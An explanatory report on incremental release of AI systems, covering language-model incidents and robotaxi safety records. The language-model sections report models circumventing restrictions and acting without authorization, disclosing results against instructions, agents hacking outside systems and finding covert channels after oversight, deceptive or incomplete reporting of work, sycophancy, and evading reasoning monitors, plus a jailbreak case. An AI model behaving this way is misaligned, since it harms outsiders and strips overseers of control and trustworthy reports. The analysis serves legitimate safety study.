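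Training data limits what such methods can achieve. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, asked whether a developer with only one dataset can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same person. If the errors come from random choices made during training, the developer can do this by repeating the training with new random choices. For example, if each repetition has an independent 20% chance of getting a particular person wrong, the chance that five models all do so is about 0.03%. The paper's proof requires a training method whose results do not depend much on which sample of data it receives.

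Training more models on the same data does not help if the data lack the necessary information. If a group makes up one in every 1,000 people, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of including none of them. Every model trained on that sample may then reject the same qualified people. Lowering the chance to 1% takes a sample of about 4,600. Cohen and colleagues also show that training two models on separate halves of the data can make joint failures rarer than using one model twice, even though each model is weaker on its own. These results apply to yes-or-no classification and do not cover the common case where companies build their products on the same pre-trained model.

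Ordinary testing software and mathematical proofs may be more useful for checking an AI's work than another language model. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that two companies with separate owners, staff and budgets can still share blind spots if they license the same AI model. He proposes measuring a checker's independence by comparing how often it misses flaws planted by someone else with how often it misses flaws made by the AI builder. If it misses 10% of the planted flaws but 30% of the builder's, it is three times as likely to miss the builder's. Tests and proofs do not share a language model's blind spots, so they can catch the types of flaws they cover. But they cannot tell whether the program's specification is itself wrong, which Ghanem leaves to people.

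### Whether people can still manage without AI

People are a useful backup only if they can do the work themselves and don't adopt the AI's mistakes. Spiro tested whether human forecasters had absorbed AI models' biases, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT. The human forecasts moved toward the models' forecasts, but they were also moving toward the truth, which explained the shift. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it doesn't rule out that the forecasters absorbed some bias. They were also considerably more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them.

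The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that introduced AI to highlight possible growths. In the three months before the introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

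The result is worrying, but the study does not show that AI caused the decline. It had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The detection rate with AI was only 25.3%, lower than the rate before AI was introduced. Since randomized trials have generally found that such systems increase detection, something else may have changed as well, such as the mix of patients.

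Randomized trials provide stronger evidence about learning. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani and colleagues assigned almost a thousand high school students in Turkey, by class, to practice mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a tutoring version or without AI. The ordinary chatbot improved practice scores by 48%, though many students asked it for the answers. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practiced without AI.

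The tutoring version improved practice scores by 127% and had no clear effect on exam scores. It gave hints instead of answers, and teachers had supplied it with the solutions and common mistakes for each problem. The harm therefore depended on the product's design, which a developer can change between releases. The trial took place at one school, and students took the exams immediately after practice, so the results do not show how long the harm lasts.

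Shen and Tamkin found a similar effect among adults in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a study from Anthropic. They asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library new to them, and gave half of the developers an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks either. Those who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better on the quiz than those who had it write the code, but they chose how to use it, so they may have been more interested in learning to begin with. The sample was small, and the quiz tested knowledge only minutes after the task.

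AI can also improve what people can do without it. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 194 Harvard physics students to learn a topic either at home with a specially designed AI tutor or in an interactive class, then swapped the groups for the next topic. Students learned substantially more with the tutor, by at least 0.7 standard deviations. The students were motivated and the material was carefully prepared, so people using a general chatbot at work may not benefit in the same way.

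Apart from the colonoscopy study, these experiments studied people who were still learning, and they show that some users never acquire a skill, not that experts lose one. This matters for staged releases because the people in an early trial usually learned their jobs before AI was available, so they can catch its mistakes and take over if the developer withdraws it. If later workers learn the job with an AI system that does most of it for them, the same model could do more harm, and withdrawing it could leave nobody able to do the work.

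## The release histories of language models

Since 2020, developers have several times had to pause, repair or withdraw a language model during a staged release. These cases show how quickly people noticed a fault and how much of the harm they could undo. They are a poor guide to how often faults occur, because outsiders mostly learn about faults that developers disclosed or users could see.

### OpenAI's long-running model

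In 2026 OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model built to work unattended for very long periods. The model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Although the trial added few users, the model could do much more without supervision than earlier models.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during a trial, a model sometimes got around technical restrictions and took unauthorized actions to finish a task. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed the problem, partly because they suited models that work for shorter periods. OpenAI noticed it because it was monitoring the trial, and paused access.

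The restrictions already had these weaknesses, but earlier models had not found them because they usually gave up when blocked. Their good record was therefore poor evidence about how a more persistent successor would behave. OpenAI's controls also checked one action at a time, so they could miss a series of individually acceptable actions that added up to something no user would have approved.

During the pause, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it for the user to review. The company then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. One of these was a command to stop every program the model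 had permission to stop in its computing environment. The rating is defensible because the damage would have been confined to that environment, but the command failed only because it timed out.

OpenAI then restored limited access. On July 20, several weeks later, it reported that it had seen no serious circumvention since.

OpenAI could not undo everything the model did. Staff had told it to share one result only inside the company, but it posted the result to a public contest in which entrants train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly closed the contribution, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cited it. One of those entries came from Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that another company was testing on the same contest. The result was a useful training technique, and its spread did no evident harm. If it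 had been a way to break into widely used software, OpenAI could not have recalled that either.

OpenAI regards the episode as evidence for iterative deployment. The episode is good evidence that a limited trial can reveal faults that tests miss, and that a developer monitoring the trial can act on them. It also shows that limiting the number of users does not limit the harm if the system can reach the outside world.

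### Misuse of GPT-3

OpenAI had learned about the limits of testing in a different way with GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. In June 2020 it began letting selected developers send requests to the model from their own software. Research inside and outside the company had suggested that the main danger was influence operations, organized campaigns that spread misleading political content.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (Brundage et al., 2022) reports that over the next two years the company detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. Some advertised dubious medical products, and others used the model to role-play racist fantasies. OpenAI had not anticipated some of these uses and had not expected others to be so common.

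OpenAI also limited the length of GPT-3's answers as a safeguard, because people running past influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. But in a pilot study of longer answers, the company found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke the rules. It came to think that short posts that make misleading content look popular might be the greater risk.

OpenAI could cut off abusers because the model ran on its own computers, but it could not take back spam they had already sent. It admitted it was slower to act where it had no clear policy. It wrote new policies, built software to detect prohibited content and developed new safety tests, because existing academic tests often did not reflect the misuse it was seeing. It then ended the waiting list for access.

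OpenAI probably could not have learned all this in a laboratory. But its count includes only the misuse it detected, and an advertisement for a fake cure is easier to recognize than a political post that looks like an ordinary person's opinion. Influence operations may therefore have been more common than they appeared. OpenAI asked what kinds of incident it might still be failing to detect. It also said it lacked a good understanding of the model's net effect on jobs, which is slow and widespread and would not be revealed by reviewing individual customers.

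GPT-3 also carried a fault from internal use into release. OpenAI at first thought of the model as an internal research project, so it filtered toxic material out of the training data less aggressively than it might have for a product. This filtering was adequate for internal use but not for release.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI gave all ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

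A week later, OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which explained what had gone wrong. The update had done well in offline evaluations, which developers run on prepared questions before release. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

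A larger A/B test would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. People often enjoy hearing that they are right, so sycophancy could improve the results. OpenAI used people's immediate approval to train the model as well as to decide whether it was ready. It had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and it concluded that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

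Users noticed the problem within days and posted examples online. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI agreed that something was wrong. That night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty update had been in general use for about four days.

The company could replace the software, but it could not take back the advice people had already received. It could have exposed far fewer people by pausing between the A/B test and the full release. If the update had gone to 1% of users over that weekend, it would have reached about 5 million weekly users instead of 500 million, still enough for people to notice and complain.

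Afterwards OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let volunteers try some updates first. It also said it would treat problems with a model's behavior as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the measurements looked good. This change is important for rare and unfamiliar faults because developers usually have no measurement for them yet.

### GPT-4o's slower harms and its retirement

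The rollback restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, and some of the most serious allegations concern the model before the April update. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o fostered their son's dependence on it and validated his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that he had misused ChatGPT and that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Raine died two weeks before the update, so restoring the previous version could not have addressed what his parents allege.

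Seven more lawsuits, filed in California in November 2025, allege that GPT-4o contributed to suicides and delusions and that OpenAI released it too soon despite internal warnings. The filings do not establish that the model caused the harm.

In GPT-4o's system card, the safety document it published in August 2024, OpenAI reported that some early testers had used language suggesting a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI said this appeared harmless but needed study over longer periods. A year later, it acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A test of single answers would miss this decline, much as OpenAI's tests for shorter tasks later missed the faults in its long-running model.

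In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations that included explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. The figure does not measure harm caused by ChatGPT, since many of these people were presumably already in distress and some may have received useful help.

To learn whether an update makes things worse, a developer has to compare similar groups of users with and without the update. If an update raised the share from 0.15% to 0.18%, an A/B test would need about 290,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. In a trial with a few thousand people, the difference would be too small to distinguish from chance variation. ChatGPT has enough users for the larger test, but only a company that already suspected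 the harm would count these conversations.

OpenAI first tried to withdraw GPT-4o on August 7, 2025, when it replaced the model in ChatGPT with GPT-5. In tests designed to provoke sycophancy, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers less than 6% of the time, compared with 14.5% for GPT-4o. Many users still objected, some because they had built their work around GPT-4o and others because they missed its warmth. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers, and Sam Altman said it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people relied on for their work.

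GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for another six months. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on February 13, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that share could still be hundreds of thousands of people.

OpenAI had removed the April update after a few days with little objection, but by August people had been using GPT-4o for 15 months. Their attachment delayed the removal of a model that was measurably more sycophantic than its replacement, even though OpenAI was technically able to remove it. The second attempt to withdraw it was easier, partly because most people had moved to newer models by then, which suggests that developers may also need to withdraw widely used systems in steps.

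### Tests that reached real systems

A laboratory test should be the smallest step, because it should expose nobody outside the laboratory. In the summer of 2026, several developers found that their tests had not been contained. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public repository where programmers download ready-made code.

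A Meta model still in development also hacked another organization's system. An independent testing company had misconfigured the test, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Google confirmed that its models had entered real companies' systems too, and *The Indian Express* reported that three companies were affected.

In these tests, containment mattered more than any earlier evidence about the models' behavior, because the testers were deliberately asking them to attack something. Anthropic nevertheless judged its models' behavior misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Models did real damage while treating the outside world as a test, whereas researchers usually worry that a model will recognize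 a test and behave better in it than in real use.

OpenAI also had a serious incident, in which its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI, writes that OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. The group adds that OpenAI's agents had been communicating on an internal message board since May 12. OpenAI erased the board in early July, but three days later the agents found another way to communicate. When a developer's monitoring is poor, its statement that it has observed no further problems is weak evidence that none occurred.

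Developers could end the tests but not undo the intrusions. For instance, removing a malicious package from a repository does not remove it from computers that have already downloaded it. OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face attack with new security measures and a two-week pause. Fortune (2026) described this as the first time the company had paused aspects of AI development over safety.

Even a low rate of containment failures matters when testing is automated. If one test in 10,000 accidentally has access to the internet, a developer that runs a million tests exposes outsiders about 100 times. If several developers hire the same testing company, one faulty setup can let models from all of them reach the internet. Making the connection physically or technically impossible is a better precaution than telling a model that its targets are imaginary, which protects nobody if they are real.

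### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic thus staged access by limiting how much each group could do with the model.

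Before the launch, Anthropic, the US and British governments and several private organizations spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic said at the launch that it expected people to find narrower methods.

Researchers at Amazon found one of these. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government issued an export control order on June 12 that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

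Anthropic withdrew Fable because of a government order that it disputed. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It supported letting the government block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

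Anthropic later found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. This is a strong argument that the reported jailbreak added little danger, although it comes from the company that wanted to make its product available again. The same method might still have worked for something worse, but Anthropic believed that it did not expose the abilities that made Mythos dangerous.

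The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, and it blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which made the product less useful.

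Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful models and began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreaks. The proposed scale rates a jailbreak by how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack takes and how easily people can find the method. It would help a developer or government avoid treating every jailbreak as an emergency. It would be less useful for a series of jailbreaks that each score low but together unlock something dangerous.

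The suspension shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours, which OpenAI could not do with GPT-2, and that withdrawal affects every user at once. The disruption was limited because Fable was three days old and Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers could go back to what they had used the week before. If Fable had been in use for a year, many of them might have had no working alternative.

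### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. GPT-6.1 Astra was better at writing and at completing difficult tasks without human help. On September 28 the company announced that it would not release it as planned.

This time OpenAI's own researchers found the fault, during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also worse about pushing ahead with tasks without asking for permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe, Jain said (Zeff 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). In a statement, Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest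 model over security concerns*).

Beaumont, writing for the Associated Press, called this a delay, but Zeff reported that OpenAI was scrapping the release to focus on future models. Later events fit Zeff's account better, since the next version was GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI published that model's safety documentation on November 17.

OpenAI found the fault before any customer used the model, so the decision is a clear success for testing and for the power to stop, but weaker evidence for learning by release. The company may have learned from earlier incidents what to look for. Beaumont reports that it had also paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorization. The decision is an encouraging change from April 2025, when OpenAI released its GPT-4o update despite its testers'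 doubts.

Several researchers welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared does not necessarily fix the cause of the problem. He also wanted independent oversight, so that such decisions would not depend on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, added that the number of agents working together can change how they behave.

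The replacement was not clearly safer than the model already in use. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blog post, summarizes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles one of the faults that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow. If he is right, a developer that checks only whether each model is as safe as the last would not notice that it was falling behind.

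Holding back a more capable model also did not stop OpenAI from giving an existing one more authority. On September 29, the day after it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI (2026) added a section on "dots" to the safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which it had already released. The section describes dots as "always-on agents built to handle everything" that run on the released model. Such agents give the model more time and freedom to act, the conditions in which the faults of OpenAI's long-running model had first appeared.

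### The cases compared

Developers could usually stop a model quickly once they knew of a fault, but they could not take back what it had already told people or done outside their own systems.

| Case | Step | What testing had shown | Who noticed | How long | Could it be undone? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020–22 | Selected developers, then wider access | Research pointed to political disinformation | OpenAI | Misuse emerged over about two years | Access, yes; spam already sent, no | New policies, tests and detection software |
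| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | All users within about a day | Good scores and user approval; some testers uneasy | Users, then OpenAI | About four days | Software, yes; advice already given, no | Behavior problems can block a launch |
| GPT-4o as a whole, 2024–26 | Wide use for 15 months before the first withdrawal | Early signs of attachment | Users, families and OpenAI | Many months | Withdrawn after a six-month reprieve; alleged harms, no | OpenAI gave notice before the final retirement |
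| Cybersecurity tests, 2026 | No intended outside exposure | Testers assumed the targets were simulated | Varied; the victim identified OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI took about a week to realize its role | Tests, yes; intrusions, no | OpenAI paused for two weeks and tightened security |
| OpenAI's long-running model, 2026 | Limited internal use | Existing tests missed the faults | OpenAI | Until OpenAI paused access | Access, yes; the public contribution, no | New tests and monitoring of whole sessions |
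| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Public release with strong safeguards | No universal jailbreak in thousands of hours | Amazon researchers | Order came after three days; suspension lasted 19 | Yes, by suspending all users | Stricter classifier, with more false alarms |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Planned public release | More deception and unauthorized action | OpenAI's researchers | Never reached the public | Nothing public to undo | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 instead |

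## The record of driverless cars

Robotaxis, which are taxis with no human driver, are much easier to judge than language models. Companies can measure their use in miles, US rules require them to report crashes, and human drivers on the same streets provide a comparison. Developers of language models can rarely say how often their systems do harm, because most of the harm goes uncounted and nobody knows what would have happened without AI. Robotaxi companies have also expanded city by city, so their history is a fairly clean example of incremental release.

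Driverless-car companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study from a research institute funded by American insurers. Only Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, volunteers its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for its competitors.

### From safety drivers to empty cars

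Waymo began in 2009 as a Google project, with trained safety drivers who could take over. It removed the drivers from some test cars near Phoenix in 2017 and opened a driverless service to the public there in 2020. It expanded to San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, then began limited service in Austin in 2024. In November 2025 it started taking passengers on freeways.

Remote workers still help the cars. When the software has low confidence about a situation, it can send a question to a worker, who answers but does not drive. This help allowed Waymo to remove the driver before the software could handle every situation alone.

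Waymo (2023) announced its first million miles without a human driver in February 2023, and by June 2026 the total had reached 271.3 million.

### Waymo's crashes compared with human crashes

Waymo compares its crashes over those 271.3 million miles with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
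|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages, and the intervals are calculated from those counts as if the human rate were exact. That rate is an estimate, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

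Waymo built the human baseline from police crash records and traffic volumes in the counties where it operates. It included only passenger vehicles and left out freeways. Since dense districts have more crashes, it gave more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raised the human injury figure because people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

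The comparison includes every crash, whoever was at fault. However, the average human driver is not a very demanding standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo would also like to compare its cars with sober drivers, but nobody records how many miles sober people drive.

Waymo carried out the study itself, which is an obvious concern, but it used public crash reports and methods from peer-reviewed papers, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. More importantly, IIHS independently reached a similar conclusion, although it had to rely on Waymo's mileage figures. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police than human drivers did, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The rate of reportable crashes was 76% lower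 than for human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

Waymo's early results also held up as the service grew. After 7.14 million miles, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo put the reduction in injury crashes at 85%, while *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites 80% from the same comparison. With 38 times as many miles, the reduction is 82%. For common crashes, the results of a fairly small release accurately predicted those of a much larger one, as supporters of incremental release would hope.

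### How many miles it takes to judge fatal crashes

Fatal crashes are too rare for the same method to work yet. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving by the same hundred cars.

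Waymo has nearly reached the first of these distances, but one of its cars has been involved in a fatal crash. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo was not at fault, but the death still counts in the comparison because the human death rate also includes crashes that the driver did not cause. A fleet with one death must drive about 435 million miles to show that its death rate is no higher than the human one, and a fleet with two must drive almost 580 million.

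The 8.8 billion miles are 32 times Waymo's total, but many decisions don't require such a strict test. A large improvement takes fewer miles to detect than a small one. If driverless cars prevent 80% of deaths, a fleet that drives 580 million miles has about an 87% chance of showing that it is safer than the average driver. At its recent rate of growth, Waymo would reach that total soon.

Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately. Its low rate of serious injuries is encouraging, because many of the same mistakes cause both serious injuries and deaths. But its 271.3 million miles combine many versions of the software, and an old version's record is weaker evidence about a new one, as Littlewood and Strigini argued about repaired programs.

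### The end of Cruise

A rare fault can go undetected through millions of miles of driving, as one did at Cruise, Waymo's main American competitor. By the autumn of 2023, Cruise, owned by General Motors, had driven more than 5 million miles without human drivers. On October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her too. The car stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

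Cruise later told the federal regulator that, without a software update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, a fleet has a 61% to 95% chance of driving 5 million miles without such a collision. All 950 Cruise cars had the same fault, and the company corrected it with a software update the following month.

Cruise's handling of the collision harmed the company more than the fault did. California suspended its driverless permits three weeks later, saying Cruise had not shown officials the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Cruise disputed this. A law firm it hired found that employees had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection but had not pointed out the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide, and its chief executive resigned. In 2024 the company admitted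 giving federal investigators a false report, and that December General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

Incremental release depends on people outside the company believing what it reports about each step. Cruise could repair its software in weeks, but it never regained their trust. Driverless service to the public suffered less because Waymo, which had its own software and permits, kept operating in San Francisco.

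### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the software sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to cross, and the car waits for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A test of one car at one dark light would probably have gone well.

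But all the cars relied on the same remote staff, and the power cut made many cars need help at the same time. Suppose the staff can answer ten requests a minute. An outage that produces nine requests a minute causes little delay, but one that produces 20 adds ten to the queue every minute, so after half an hour a new request has to wait 30 minutes. The harm from an outage grows much faster once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them.

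In a filing to California regulators, Waymo (2026) reported that requests rose far above normal at about 5 p.m. and that it suspended its service at 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 Waymo cars operating in the affected area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without help. Waymo cautions that some of these stops had other causes, such as congestion. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

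*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and that others got in the way of firefighters responding to two fires. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. The power cut had overwhelmed both the hotline and the remote staff, so the city lost its backup when it needed it. Waymo's crash comparison includes none of these incidents because they were not crashes.

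The fault came from the confirmation requests, which Waymo had introduced as a precaution during its early deployment. Waymo says they worked well in smaller outages, so its experience with small failures gave it false reassurance about a large one. Stanford CIS, a center for research on law and technology, noted that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, another effect that might not show up in a small fleet.

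People outside the company had seen the danger before the accident. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, told Axios (*Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025) that it "should have been so, so obvious". Jeffrey Tumlin, who used to run San Francisco's transportation agency, told KQED that the city had spent six years asking robotaxi companies what their cars would do after an earthquake. A smaller warning came during an emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo's hotline without getting effective help, according to SFMTA.

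Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to tell every car that an area has lost power. These changes should help in another blackout, but an earthquake could also take down the phone network, leaving cars unable to receive that information or contact remote staff. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle this.

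### The stoppage in Wuhan

Three months later, on the evening of March 31, 2026, at least 100 robotaxis operated by Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in Wuhan, China, according to Reuters (2026). Police blamed a "system failure". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, said in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) that a breakdown in communication with Baidu's central system was a more likely cause than a fault in the driving software.

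If the cars stopped because they had lost contact, they did what their designers intended. Stopping is a sensible precaution for one car on a quiet street, but it is dangerous when a hundred cars do it on main roads. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road, and a trip that normally took 20 minutes lasted nearly two hours. Other vehicles ran into some of the stopped cars, though police reported no injuries.

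Baidu suspended the service in Wuhan for about four months and then restarted it in some suburban districts. By September it had not published the cause or explained what it had changed, according to the Chinese news site FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Other companies therefore had few details to learn from. A proposed Chinese standard would require cars to handle a lost connection safely by themselves, according to 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026). This would remove the weakness the cars share, whereas a more reliable connection would only make failures rarer.

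The failure also affected Baidu's competitors. Gioino (2026) reports that Beijing halted new approvals a few weeks later. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that Beijing restored them in July.

### The school-bus recall

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and wait until it has finished loading. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began stopping for buses and then driving on too soon. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the federal regulator NHTSA, traces the fault to a software release dated August 20. Waymo had previously designed its cars to avoid blocking buses. The new release changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior, so a car could wrongly determine that it was blocking the bus and should move.

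Each part had seemed safe before the update combined them. The release spread the fault to 3,067 cars. Waymo noticed the first known case on September 22, identified the cause in October, and installed a correction in stages between November 5 and November 17. Nobody could retrain that many human drivers in 12 days, but cars that share a design can receive corrections as quickly as errors. Waymo corrected this fault before it caused any collisions.

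The correction did not end the problem. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human drivers also illegally passed the bus, but the Waymo case shows why updating the driving software may not be enough when people are part of the system.

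In November 2026 the regulator began investigating whether the recall had worked. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026) reports that most of the incidents it was examining happened after Waymo said the update was complete. According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026), Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March. That suggests improvement, though police do not see every violation.

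### Closed freeway lanes

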